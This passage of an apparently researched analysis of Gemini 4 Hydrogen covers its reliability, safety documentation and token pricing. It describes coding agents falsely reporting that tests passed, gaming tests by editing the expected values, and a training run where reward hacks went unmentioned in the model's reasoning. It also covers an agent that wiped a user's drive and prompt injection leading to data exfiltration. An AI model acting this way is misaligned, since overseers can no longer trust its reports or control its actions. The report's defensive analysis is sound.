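An agent can also report work it hasn't done. In the date-parser repair, the programmer may read only the final 200-token summary. The model could write in that summary that the test passes when it never ran the test or misread the result. The harness's log would show what happened, so the false statement is easy to catch if someone checks the log.

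Some fabrications do less damage in an agent than in a chatbot. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program typically crashes on the next run, the harness returns the error message and the model can correct itself. Errors that produce no message, such as a wrong assumption about which time zone the dates use, are worse.

### Google's claim of five times fewer fabrications

Rojas reports Google's claim that Hydrogen "cuts fabricated claims by more than fivefold" compared with 3.8 Flash. He doesn't name the test or say what Google counted, so the claim could mean several different things.

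A fabricated claim might be about an outside fact, such as the release date of a software library, or about the agent's own work. Programmers who delegate whole tasks would care more about the second kind, and a model could improve a great deal on one without improving on the other.

It is also unclear whether Google counted total fabrications or the share of statements that were fabricated. Suppose 3.8 Flash made 1,000 statements, 50 of them fabricated, and Hydrogen made 500, 10 of them fabricated. The total would have fallen by a factor of 5, but the rate by a factor of only 2.5, from 5% to 2%.

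The thinking levels Google used are also uncertain. Rojas mentions Hydrogen's default setting in the same sentence, but only when discussing speed. If Google ran both models at their defaults, it compared Hydrogen at high with 3.8 Flash at medium, and the extra reasoning may explain some of the improvement. A team that lowers Hydrogen to medium to save money might then lose some of that improvement.

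Even a true fivefold reduction matters more or less depending on the starting rate. If a fraction *p* of an agent's final reports contain a fabrication, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in twenty jobs is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}.$$

For a programmer who runs twenty jobs a day, cutting *p*, the chance that a job produces a false report, from 5% to 1% lowers the chance of at least one false report in a day from 64% to 18%. That is about one day in every five or six. Cutting *p* from 50% to 10% is also a fivefold improvement, but the programmer would still get at least one false report on 88% of days.

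### Wrong guesses and admitted ignorance

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, lets a model say that it doesn't know. An ordinary quiz gives the same zero for a wrong answer and for no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis separates the two with a figure it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}.$$

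The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than declines, among those it doesn't answer correctly. It describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, and shouldn't be read as the share of its answers that are false. For example, suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. If the other gets 2 wrong and declines 38, its rate is 5%. A third model that answers 90 correctly and gets 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, although it gives half as many wrong answers as the first.

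Artificial Analysis published the following rates in its October post on Carbon and its November post on GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Thinking level | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% | Late October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | Late October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% | Late October |
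| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | None found | – |

Voss gives a different figure for Carbon, 4.2%, and attributes it to version 1.1 of the test, updated on 7 November. The 4.2% may be the share of *all* questions that Carbon answered wrongly. That would match the 11% rate if Carbon answered about 62% correctly, since 11% of the remaining 38% is 4.2%. The new version might also have changed the result, or Voss might have reported Argon's figure as Carbon's. The article isn't a very careful source, since it calls Carbon "unreleased" three days after its general release.

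*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate, which conflicts with Argon's 4% unless the comparison excludes Argon. The 11% figure is safer to use because it comes from the testing firm and has a stated thinking level. By either figure, Carbon guesses far less often than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Artificial Analysis must have tested Hydrogen on these questions, because they count toward its published Intelligence Index score. Argon and Carbon, which belong to the same family, have low rates, so Hydrogen plausibly does too. But Carbon's rate is nearly three times Argon's, so their rates are a poor basis for estimating Hydrogen's exact rate.

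A good result would also be only indirect evidence about coding, because AA-Omniscience tests what models can answer from memory, while a coding agent can open a file to check what a function does. A tendency to admit ignorance should help when the agent can't find the cause of a bug. It may do less to prevent a false report that the tests passed, because the agent already has the test results or could get them with one command.

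### No safety document found for Hydrogen

AI companies usually release a new model with a "model card", a short document on how they built and tested it. Searches found no card or safety report for Hydrogen. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, lists Argon and 3.8 Flash but not Hydrogen, Carbon or Neon. The newest entry in the version consulted dates from 5 November, a week before Hydrogen's release, so Hydrogen's absence is weak evidence that it has no card. For Argon and the four most recent Flash models, the date in the index matches the release date. If Google did the same for Hydrogen, it published a card on 12 November.

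Google has been late with a model card before. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), critics complained that the company had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, apparently breaking voluntary pledges from 2023. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, that outside testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked the model, and that it was meeting the commitments it had made in Seoul. It had said earlier that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Waiting for a final version wouldn't excuse a missing card for Hydrogen, which Google released as a finished product.

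Google disclosed much more about Argon. On 13 October, the day it released the model, the company published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). That month it also issued a long technical report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses whether the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others. The report also covers attempts to get around the model's safeguards, testing by outside organizations and the risk of losing control of the model. Google found no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved.

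A programmer would probably learn most from the report's alignment assessment, which covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a request while defeating its purpose. Overreach means going beyond what the user authorized, whatever the reason, as when an agent deletes files outside its project.

The Argon report's findings may not apply to Hydrogen, even though Hydrogen is the smaller model. It is reasonable to expect a smaller model to be less dangerous for weapons and cyberattacks if it is also less capable. But Hydrogen is about level with Argon on the Intelligence Index, so general ability gives no clear reason to assume that it is less capable in these areas. The same expectation doesn't hold for mistakes and cheating, because a less capable model may misread instructions more often, and two models from the same company can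 pick up different habits in training.

### Passing a test without fixing the bug

Specification gaming is a particular problem in programming because programmers often use tests to decide whether the work is finished. In the date-parser repair, an agent could change the date that the test expects, or write code that returns the right answer only for that date. Either way, the test passes and the bug remains. A programmer can catch the first trick by checking whether any test files have changed, and the second by running new tests that the agent hasn't seen.

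Models can learn such tricks, known as "reward hacking", in training, where passing a test earns a reward. An experiment in the Argon report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests that programmers may not always be able to spot reward hacking by reading the model's reasoning. Google examined a small training run that put pressure on both the model's written reasoning and its answers. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%.

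The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

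Google said the run was "not part of any production model", so the 36.4% figure doesn't measure how often Argon or Hydrogen cheats. The result still suggests that clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence of honest work. Cheng adds that Gemini models, even weaker ones, are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A reviewer will learn more from checking the changed files and rerunning the tests than from reading the agent's reasoning.

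### Data loss in Antigravity

A widely reported case of data loss in Antigravity happened almost a year before Hydrogen's release, so it involved an older model. In December 2025 the technology news site The Register reported that an agent had wiped the D: drive of a photographer in Greece who was using it to build a small program to sort pictures. To clear the project's temporary files, the agent ran a Windows command that deletes folders, but ran it on the top level of the drive instead of the project folder. The user had chosen "Turbo" mode, which let the agent run commands without asking. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

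Antigravity had three settings for running commands at the time. "Off" required approval for every command that wasn't on an approved list, "Auto" let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and "Turbo" ran everything except commands on a blocked list. Google may have changed the names and defaults since, so new Hydrogen users there should check them first. A blocked list gives limited protection because an agent can still delete files with a short script that contains none of the blocked commands.

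Approving each command is safer but hard to keep up, especially with a faster model. In Artificial Analysis' coding tests, 3.8 Flash took a turn every few seconds. Not every turn runs a command, but a person who has to answer requests at close to that pace will soon stop reading them.

Limiting what the agent can reach is more practical. A programmer can run it in a virtual machine or container, an isolated environment that contains only a copy of the project. Google's Managed Agents service already works in such an environment. Version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, helps with bad edits, but in the Greek case a backup on the same drive would have been lost with everything else.

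Isolation doesn't fully protect against "prompt injection", a weakness that affects coding agents from every company. An agent reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, any of which can contain text written to look like instructions. The model receives that text in the same context window as the programmer's request and may follow it. If the agent also has passwords and internet access, it could send private data to a stranger. Programmers can reduce the danger by giving the agent only the passwords the job requires and restricting the sites it can contact.

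## Price per token

Google publishes Hydrogen's full rates, so its price is far better documented than its reliability. Hydrogen costs less than half as much per token as Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5. But until the end of December it costs twice as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model it succeeds, and Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a small model at a fifteenth of its rates.

### The rate card

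Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists the same $1.50 and $7.50 rates that Google announced at launch, along with other rates for faster or slower service. The Contributor and free tiers in the table come from a summary of Google's developer pricing page by the software directory TrustList. Rates are in dollars per million tokens.

| Service tier | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Condition |
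|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | None |
| Priority | $2.70 | $0.135 | $13.50 | None; requests avoid the queue |
| Flex | $0.75 | $0.0375 | $3.75 | Slower and less reliable replies |
| Batch | $0.75 | $0.0375 | $3.75 | Results may take up to a day |
| Contributor | $0.75 | Not given | $3.75 | Invitation only; Google may use the data |
| Free | Free | Free | Free | Lower usage limits; Google may use the data |

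Cached input is text that Google processed in an earlier request, and fresh input is all other input. Antigravity subscribers use a quota instead of paying these rates.

Output costs five times as much as fresh input and includes thinking tokens, so a short question can be expensive. In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked the Gemini 4 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in code. At the high thinking level, Carbon used 40 input tokens and 20,305 output tokens, which cost 20.31 cents in total. The input accounted for less than a hundredth of a cent. At Hydrogen's rates, the same token counts would have cost about 15 cents.

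Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster, lower-cost model for coding* (2026) describes Hydrogen's pricing as flat, with no surcharge for long requests. Some older models do have a surcharge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, costs $2 per million input tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 per million for longer ones, with the higher rate applied to the whole request. Going from 200,000 to 201,000 tokens therefore raises the input bill from $0.40 to about $0.80. On Hydrogen, the same increase adds less than one cent to a $0.30 bill. Longer requests still cost more in total, and sending a 600,000-token repository once costs $0.90.

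Customers pay 10% more to keep processing within a region. ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the European Union rates as $1.65 per million input tokens and $8.25 per million output tokens. An agent's Google Search queries are free for the first 5,000 a month, an allowance shared with the customer's other Gemini 3 and 4 models, and then cost $14 per thousand. One paid query costs as much as about 1,900 output tokens, but Google Cloud doesn't charge for the text a search returns.

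Google Cloud normally doesn't charge for failed requests. Since 13 November, however, if the connection times out during an answer longer than 32,000 tokens, the customer still pays for the tokens that can be retrieved. A million-token answer costs $7.50 at Standard rates, so a developer who uses long decode has good reason to run it in the background.

### What customers give up for a discount

Flex halves the price of requests in return for lower priority on Google's servers. Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* says this means "making them less reliable, and adding latency". Developers only need to change one setting, `service_tier`, to use it. Google recommends Flex for agents that browse or think in the background.

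A Flex reply can take one to fifteen minutes, and an agent has to wait for each reply before making the next call. The five-call date-parser repair could therefore involve 5 to 75 minutes of waiting. That is tolerable for a job that runs overnight but not for a programmer watching the screen. The harness also needs to retry failed requests, or one refusal could end the job halfway through. ModelIndex.ai recorded 100% uptime for Hydrogen on Flex the morning after its release, but that period is far too short to show how often requests fail when Google's servers are busy.

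Batch has the same rates as Flex, but the developer submits a file of requests and collects the answers later, normally within 24 hours. It is a poor fit for an agent loop, since five dependent calls could take five days. Batch suits requests that don't depend on one another, such as asking Hydrogen to look for a known security flaw in each of a thousand files. With 3,000 tokens per file and 500 per answer, that costs $4.13 on Batch and $8.25 on Standard.

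In return for the lower price, customers on the free and Contributor tiers let Google use their data to improve its products. For a coding agent, that data includes every file the agent opens, so it could contain an employer's unpublished code or a password left in a settings file. Google doesn't use content from the ordinary paid tiers this way. An open-source maintainer has less to lose because the code is already public, but Contributor is still in private preview, so few developers can choose it.

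Priority costs 80% more than Standard and is for requests that mustn't wait in a queue. It makes most sense for a product whose customers are waiting for a response. A programmer would notice a difference only when Standard requests were queuing, but would pay the extra 80% on every call.

### How caching changes an agent's bill

The 95% discount on cached input matters more to agents than to most other users, because so much of what they read is repeated. The hundred-call job described earlier reads 5.45 million tokens in total, but only 104,000 of them are new. Without caching, the input would cost $8.18. If Google recognized all the repeated text, the cost would be

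$$0.104 \times \$1.50 + 5.346 \times \$0.075 \approx \$0.56,$$

where the token counts are in millions.

That is the best case, because developers can arrange their prompts to make a cache match more likely but can't guarantee one. The *Gemini Implicit Caching Billing Guide* from APIYI, which resells access to Gemini, warns that Google's automatic caching finds a match less often than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and advises customers to budget as if there were no discount. The guide predates Gemini 4, and Google may have improved the system since. Developers can check how often they get a match, because the API reports how many tokens in each request came from the cache.

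From 12 January 2027, Google Cloud will also charge for putting text into the cache, at $1.875 per million tokens for Hydrogen. This is 25% above the ordinary input rate, so it most likely replaces that rate for text Google stores. The input cost of the hundred-call job would then rise from $0.56 to $0.60. If Google instead added the new charge to the ordinary rate, the input would cost $0.75, still a small fraction of the uncached price. A program that sends each prompt once would do worse, since it could pay the surcharge and never use the stored text.

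### The temporary discount on Gemini 3.8 Flash

Hydrogen has cost more than its predecessor, 3.8 Flash, since launch because Google is selling 3.8 Flash at an introductory half price until 31 December 2026. After that, the input and output rates for 3.8 Flash will rise to match Hydrogen's.

| Rate per million tokens | Hydrogen | 3.8 Flash until 31 December | 3.8 Flash from 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
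| Fresh input | $1.50 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.075 | $0.15 |
| Output | $7.50 | $3.75 | $7.50 |

Hydrogen's cached rate is the same as 3.8 Flash's today and will be half of 3.8 Flash's in January. Input for the hundred-call job now costs $0.48 on 3.8 Flash, a little less than the $0.56 on Hydrogen, but the 3.8 Flash cost will rise to $0.96 in January. An agent that rereads a long history could be cheaper to run on Hydrogen from January 1, even if it uses the same number of tokens on both models.

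A business that switches to Hydrogen before January could see its bill more than double, because output tokens cost twice as much and the higher default thinking level usually produces more of them. Waiting until January or setting the thinking level to medium avoids part of the increase.

Google's faster, cheaper models have become more expensive over the past year. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at $1.50 for input and $9 for output, Willison pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that this was three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Hydrogen has the same input rate as 3.5 Flash and a slightly lower output rate. Google still sells a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30 and $2.50.

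### Rates for other models

The rates below for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Aleinikov, and those for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna come from Willison. The rates for Neon and Carbon come from Google Cloud.

| Model | Input | Output | Output rate relative to Hydrogen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, since 1 December | $4.00 | $20.00 | 2.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 2.7 times |
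| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | 2 times |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, until 30 November | $2.00 | $10.00 | 1.3 times |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | **$1.50** | **$7.50** | **–** |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | One fifteenth |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | One fifteenth |

For its first eighteen days, Hydrogen was only 25% cheaper than Carbon, Google's top model, which had an introductory price of $2 and $10. Willison, who found the Gemini 4 pricing "*really* confusing", expected Hydrogen to make more sense once Carbon's price doubled on 1 December. He put the new saving at 75%, but Hydrogen's $1.50 is 62.5% less than Carbon's $4.

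Neon on Flex or Batch costs $1.50 and $7.50, the same as Hydrogen on Standard. A programmer who can wait could therefore pay the same rate for Neon, which scores seven points higher on the Intelligence Index when both models run at xhigh. Hydrogen on Priority costs only 10% less than Neon on Standard.

The rates for Haiku and Luna are the main reason to doubt that Hydrogen is cheap for the market as a whole. Those rates don't show whether the two models can do the same coding work, but a team would want to try one of them first for simple edits or sorting bug reports. OpenAI's Sol models, the cheaper alternatives to its flagship Astra, may be closer rivals to Hydrogen, but searches found no confirmed rate for them.

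Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can cost even less. The price tracker CostHawk listed a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 at $0.068 and $0.225 in mid-November, so Hydrogen's output rate is 33 times as high. Gemma's license also lets a company run the model on its own computers and pay only for hardware and electricity, not per token. The comparison is uneven, though, because according to Google's *Gemma 4*, the model comes from the research behind Gemini 3, a generation before Hydrogen.

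### The cost of a ten-turn session

The rates can be combined into a bill for one turn, meaning one call to the model and its reply. If the model reads *c* cached tokens and *f* fresh ones and writes *o* tokens, then

$$\text{cost of one turn} = \frac{c\,r_c + f\,r_f + o\,r_o}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

where each *r* is the matching rate in dollars per million tokens. Aleinikov compares Hydrogen with Opus 5.5 over ten turns, each with 80,000 cached tokens, 4,000 fresh ones and 6,000 of output. One turn on Hydrogen costs

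$$\frac{80{,}000 \times 0.075 + 4{,}000 \times 1.50 + 6{,}000 \times 7.50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.057.$$

Over ten turns, the two bills break down as follows:

| | Tokens | Hydrogen | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 800,000 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| Fresh input | 40,000 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.45 | $1.20 |
| **Total** | **900,000** | **$0.57** | **$1.52** |

Output makes up less than 7% of the tokens but 79% of the bill. Halving the output would save $0.225 on Hydrogen, while removing all the fresh input would save only $0.06. For a session like this, lowering the thinking level is likely to save more than trimming the prompt.

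Aleinikov's total for Opus 5.5 implies a cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens, or 5% of its input rate. If the true cached rate were 10% of the input rate, the session would cost $1.68. At the same token counts, Neon would cost $1.14 and Carbon $1.52. 3.8 Flash would cost about $0.32 now and $0.63 from January.

The example assumes perfect caching. Google can't have cached the first 80,000 tokens unless an earlier session sent them, and paying the full rate for them once raises Hydrogen's bill to $0.68. If half of the cached text failed to match on every turn, the example's original bill would double to $1.14. With no caching at all, it would reach $1.71, more than Opus 5.5 with perfect caching. The cache would have to miss more than five-sixths of the repeated text for Hydrogen to lose its price advantage, which seems unlikely in a well-built harness.

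The comparison also assumes that both models take ten turns and use the same number of tokens. Token counts can differ even for identical text because each company divides text into tokens differently, and a model that reasons longer or needs more attempts will use more tokens. If everything else stayed the same, Hydrogen would cost as much as Opus 5.5 if it wrote about 18,700 tokens per turn, roughly three times the 6,000 in the example.

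## Cost per completed task

Despite its low token rates, Hydrogen is not the cheapest model per completed task. It costs an average of $1.87 per task on the Intelligence Index at its default high thinking level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores six points higher and costs about $0.94 per task, even though OpenAI charges a third more per token, because Hydrogen uses far more tokens. Hydrogen is still much cheaper per task than Neon, Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5 at the settings that give those models their best scores.

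### How a low rate gives a high bill

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and models can differ as much in token use as in price. In *实测丨GPT 6.1 Sol 硬刚 Sonnet 5.5*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone compared GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which have the same price per token, and reported that the cost of an agent task differed by a factor of 3.5.

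Google's Argon has standard rates that are 40% of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra, but it cost more per task. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. At standard rates, Argon therefore cost $3.98 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. Google's half-price launch offer made Argon cheaper per task at first.

GPT-6 Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the two cost about the same per coding task because Astra used a third as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

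Agents make such differences larger because the model rereads the history on each extra call. The hundred-call job described earlier uses 5.45 million input tokens. If a less direct model needed 130 calls for the same job, it would read about 9 million, or 66% more input for 30% more calls. Caching makes most of that rereading cheap, but the extra output is still billed at the full rate.

### How Artificial Analysis measures cost per task

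Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June. The firm divided the total cost of running a model through the Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. The total includes failed attempts, so "cost per task" here means the average cost of one attempt at a task.

Artificial Analysis now labels the figure a "weighted average cost". The current Index has 5,156 distinct tasks, of which only 198 are coding tasks and 4,000 are questions that the model answers without tools. An unweighted average would mostly reflect the cost of answering those questions. If the firm uses the same weights for cost as for the score, coding tasks account for a quarter of the result.

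The calculation also accounts for caching. Artificial Analysis combines the token counts each provider reports with live measurements of the model's cache hit rate. Hydrogen's cost figure should therefore already reflect any weakness in Google's automatic caching, which developers would have to guess at if they worked from the rate card.

Costs from different versions of the Index aren't comparable, for the same reason that scores aren't. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), which used the older version. It costs $1.27 on the current version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), although OpenAI's rates haven't changed. Argon's cost also rose, from $3.98 to $7.68. On the current version, Hydrogen costs $1.87 per task, about 1.5 times as much as Sol. Comparing it with Sol's older figure would wrongly put the ratio at 2.6.

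The table uses the current version and standard prices. The Hydrogen figures come from Artificial Analysis via Aleinikov, and the rest come from the firm's own posts. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated as 15% of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24 because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives only the percentage.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Output rate per million | Cost per task |
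|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | $10.00 | About $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $20.00 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $10.00 | $1.27 |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen, high** | **51** | **$7.50** | **$1.87** |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen, xhigh** | **54** | **$7.50** | **$3.16** |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | About 60 | $15.00 | Under $3.88 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $15.00 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | $20.00 | $7.68 |
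| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | $20.00 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $20.00 | $10.04 |

Hydrogen compares very well with Google's other models. At its high setting, it scores a point more than Argon for a quarter of the cost. It compares badly with OpenAI's models, because both Sol models beat Hydrogen's best score for less than Hydrogen costs at its default setting.

Artificial Analysis also plots the "Pareto frontier" of Index score and cost per task. A model is on the frontier if no other model scores at least as high at a lower cost. On 17 November, five days after Hydrogen's release, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on it, so a customer choosing purely by score and cost would have had no reason to pick Hydrogen at any setting.

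The models with the lowest rates suit work that doesn't need Hydrogen's ability. Claude Haiku 5.5, at a fifteenth of Hydrogen's rates, scores 36 at max, 15 points below Hydrogen at high. Meta's Muse Ember also scores 36, at a third of Haiku's cost per task. GPT-6.1 Terra is a more direct competitor to Hydrogen. At max, it cost $0.96 per Index task in October and scored 42% on FrontierCode, four points below Opus 5.5, the leader at the time.

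### How many tokens Hydrogen uses

The French trade publication LeMagIT reached a similar view four days after Hydrogen's release. Its article *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) calls the model a good replacement for 3.8 Flash but says it uses too many tokens. The article attributes this to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but adds that this reasoning has become easier to read.

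According to one unconfirmed figure, Hydrogen generated 304 million output tokens across the whole Index at xhigh, about four times the median of 73 million. At $7.50 per million tokens, this output would cost $2,280. Argon generated 110 million tokens on the older version of the Index, where the median was 82 million.

The costs per task allow a check that doesn't depend on the 304 million. Hydrogen's rates for fresh input, cached input and output are each exactly 37.5% of Carbon's. They are also half of Neon's and three-quarters of Sol's. Multiplying another model's cost per task by the matching fraction gives what its tokens would have cost at Hydrogen's rates. Any remaining difference comes from the number and mix of tokens. (The method ignores the extra that some companies charge for storing text in the cache.)

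| Compared with | Its cost at Hydrogen's rates | Hydrogen's token use, high | Hydrogen's token use, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | $0.70 | 2.7 times | 4.5 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | $0.95 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| Carbon, high | $2.91 | 0.64 times | 1.09 times |
| Neon, xhigh | $3.22 | 0.58 times | 0.98 times |

"Token use" here weights each kind of token by its price. Hydrogen at xhigh uses about as many tokens as Neon at xhigh, so its saving over Neon comes almost entirely from its lower token prices. At high, Hydrogen uses noticeably fewer tokens than either of the larger Gemini models. Sol is much more token-efficient than the others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and Artificial Analysis' measurements support this. On Artificial Analysis' chart of score against output tokens per task, every model on the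 frontier is OpenAI's except Claude Fable 5.2.

Output accounts for about a third of the cost of an Index task for both Carbon and Opus 5.5. According to Artificial Analysis, Carbon writes 123,000 output tokens per task, which at $20 per million come to $2.46 of its $7.76 total. Opus 5.5 writes 173,000. The remaining $5.30 of Carbon's bill pays for input, which could be anywhere from 1.3 million tokens, if all were fresh, to 26.5 million, if all were cached. In Aleinikov's ten-turn session, by contrast, output makes up 79% of Hydrogen's bill. Rereading takes a larger share of the cost in long jobs with many turns, so fewer turns and better caching would save a programmer more on those jobs than the ten-turn example suggests.

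### What the xhigh setting buys

Going from high to xhigh raises Hydrogen's score from 51 to 54 and its cost per task from $1.87 to $3.16, a 69% increase that works out to 43 cents per additional point.

Neon is usually a better use of the extra money. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at high matches Carbon's score of about 60 points at less than half of Carbon's standard cost, which puts Neon under $3.88. A customer already paying $3.16 for Hydrogen at xhigh could get about six more points for at most 72 cents more. Moving from Hydrogen at high to Neon costs at most about 22 cents per additional point, half the per-point cost of moving to Hydrogen at xhigh.

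There are exceptions. Developers on the free tier can't use Neon, and xhigh costs them no money but counts against their usage limits. Some tasks may also benefit from xhigh far more than the average task does. Antigravity subscribers don't pay per task, but Aleinikov warns that xhigh uses up their quota faster.

We found no cost per task for Hydrogen at its low or medium settings, where the largest savings may be. Cost and score can vary widely between settings on other models. Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at low and $10.04 at max, and its score rises from 35 to 58. GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20 points between its lowest and highest settings. If Hydrogen's score drops by a similar amount at low, that setting would make sense only for simple work, even if it saves money.

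### The break-even with Opus 5.5

In Aleinikov's ten-turn session, Hydrogen could write about three times as much output before it cost as much as Opus 5.5. With $0.12 of input and $0.45 of output on Hydrogen's bill, the exact multiple *k* comes from

$$0.12 + 0.45k = 1.52, \qquad k \approx 3.1.$$

In practice the limit is a little lower, because the harness may send the extra text back as input. If it sends all of it back, billed at the fresh input rate on the next turn and the cached rate after that, the limit falls to about 2.7 times. The same limit applies if Hydrogen's turns are the same size as Opus 5.5's but it needs more of them. Hydrogen could take 26 turns on a task that takes Opus 5.5 ten and still cost slightly less.

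Anthropic's prices make little difference to this result. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists the cached rate of $0.20 that Aleinikov's total implies, as well as a charge of $5 per million tokens for storing text in the cache. If that charge applied to all of the session's fresh input, Opus 5.5 would cost $1.56 and the output limit would be 3.2.

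On the Index, Hydrogen uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5.5 at max, so it is far from using enough extra tokens to cancel out its lower rates. Opus 5.5's $10.04 per task would be $3.77 at Hydrogen's rates, which means Hydrogen uses about half as many tokens at high and 84% as many at xhigh. But Aleinikov notes that Opus 5.5's default is medium, and the published figures don't include the cost of that setting. As a rough estimate from the two ends of its range, Opus 5.5 would reach Hydrogen's score of 51 at about $5 per task if each doubling of cost added the same number of points. Hydrogen would still be much cheaper, though by less than in the comparison with max.

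Anthropic is also trying to reduce how many tokens its models need. According to Franzen, Anthropic cut its input and output rates by 20% with Opus 5.5 but says typical workloads cost about 40% less. Part of the additional saving comes from cheaper cached input, and Anthropic attributes the rest to the model using fewer tokens per task. If competitors kept doing this, Hydrogen's advantage would shrink even if its rates stayed the same.

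### Whether the Index exaggerates everyday costs

An ordinary bug fix probably costs far less than $1.87, because the Index's tasks are harder. They include research-level physics problems and office projects that contain thousands of source files and allow an agent up to 500 turns. The coding tests are also hard, and the best model scored only 46% on FrontierCode when the current version came out in October.

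The five-call date-parser repair uses 39,500 input tokens and 900 output tokens. On Hydrogen it costs 6.6 cents without caching or reasoning, about a twenty-eighth of the $1.87 average for an Index task. The objection is therefore right about the dollar amounts, and multiplying the number of small repairs by $1.87 would overestimate their cost.

It is less clear that the ranking would change. The same repair would cost 8.8 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, so Hydrogen starts out 2.2 cents cheaper. That difference pays for about 2,900 of Hydrogen's output tokens, or fewer than 600 per call, so a modest amount of extra reasoning would erase it. More generally, Hydrogen is cheaper than Sol as long as it uses less than a third more tokens, but on the Index it uses at least 2.7 times as many. Hydrogen could still be cheaper on easy tasks, where both models might reason only briefly.

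GPT-6 Astra's lower token use offset its higher per-token prices on coding-agent tests, but not on the broader Index. Hydrogen's cost on coding tasks could likewise be lower or higher than its Index cost suggests.

Tests of coding agents would settle this more directly, but searches found no cost per task for Hydrogen on them. For three other combinations of model and harness, Artificial Analysis published these figures in November:

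| Model and harness | Coding Agent Index | Cost per coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max), Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon costs 7% more per task here than on the Intelligence Index, and Opus 5.5 costs 26% more. If Hydrogen followed the same pattern, a coding task would cost roughly $2.00 to $2.35 at high. This is only a guess from two models, but their costs provide no evidence that serious coding work is cheaper than the Index average.

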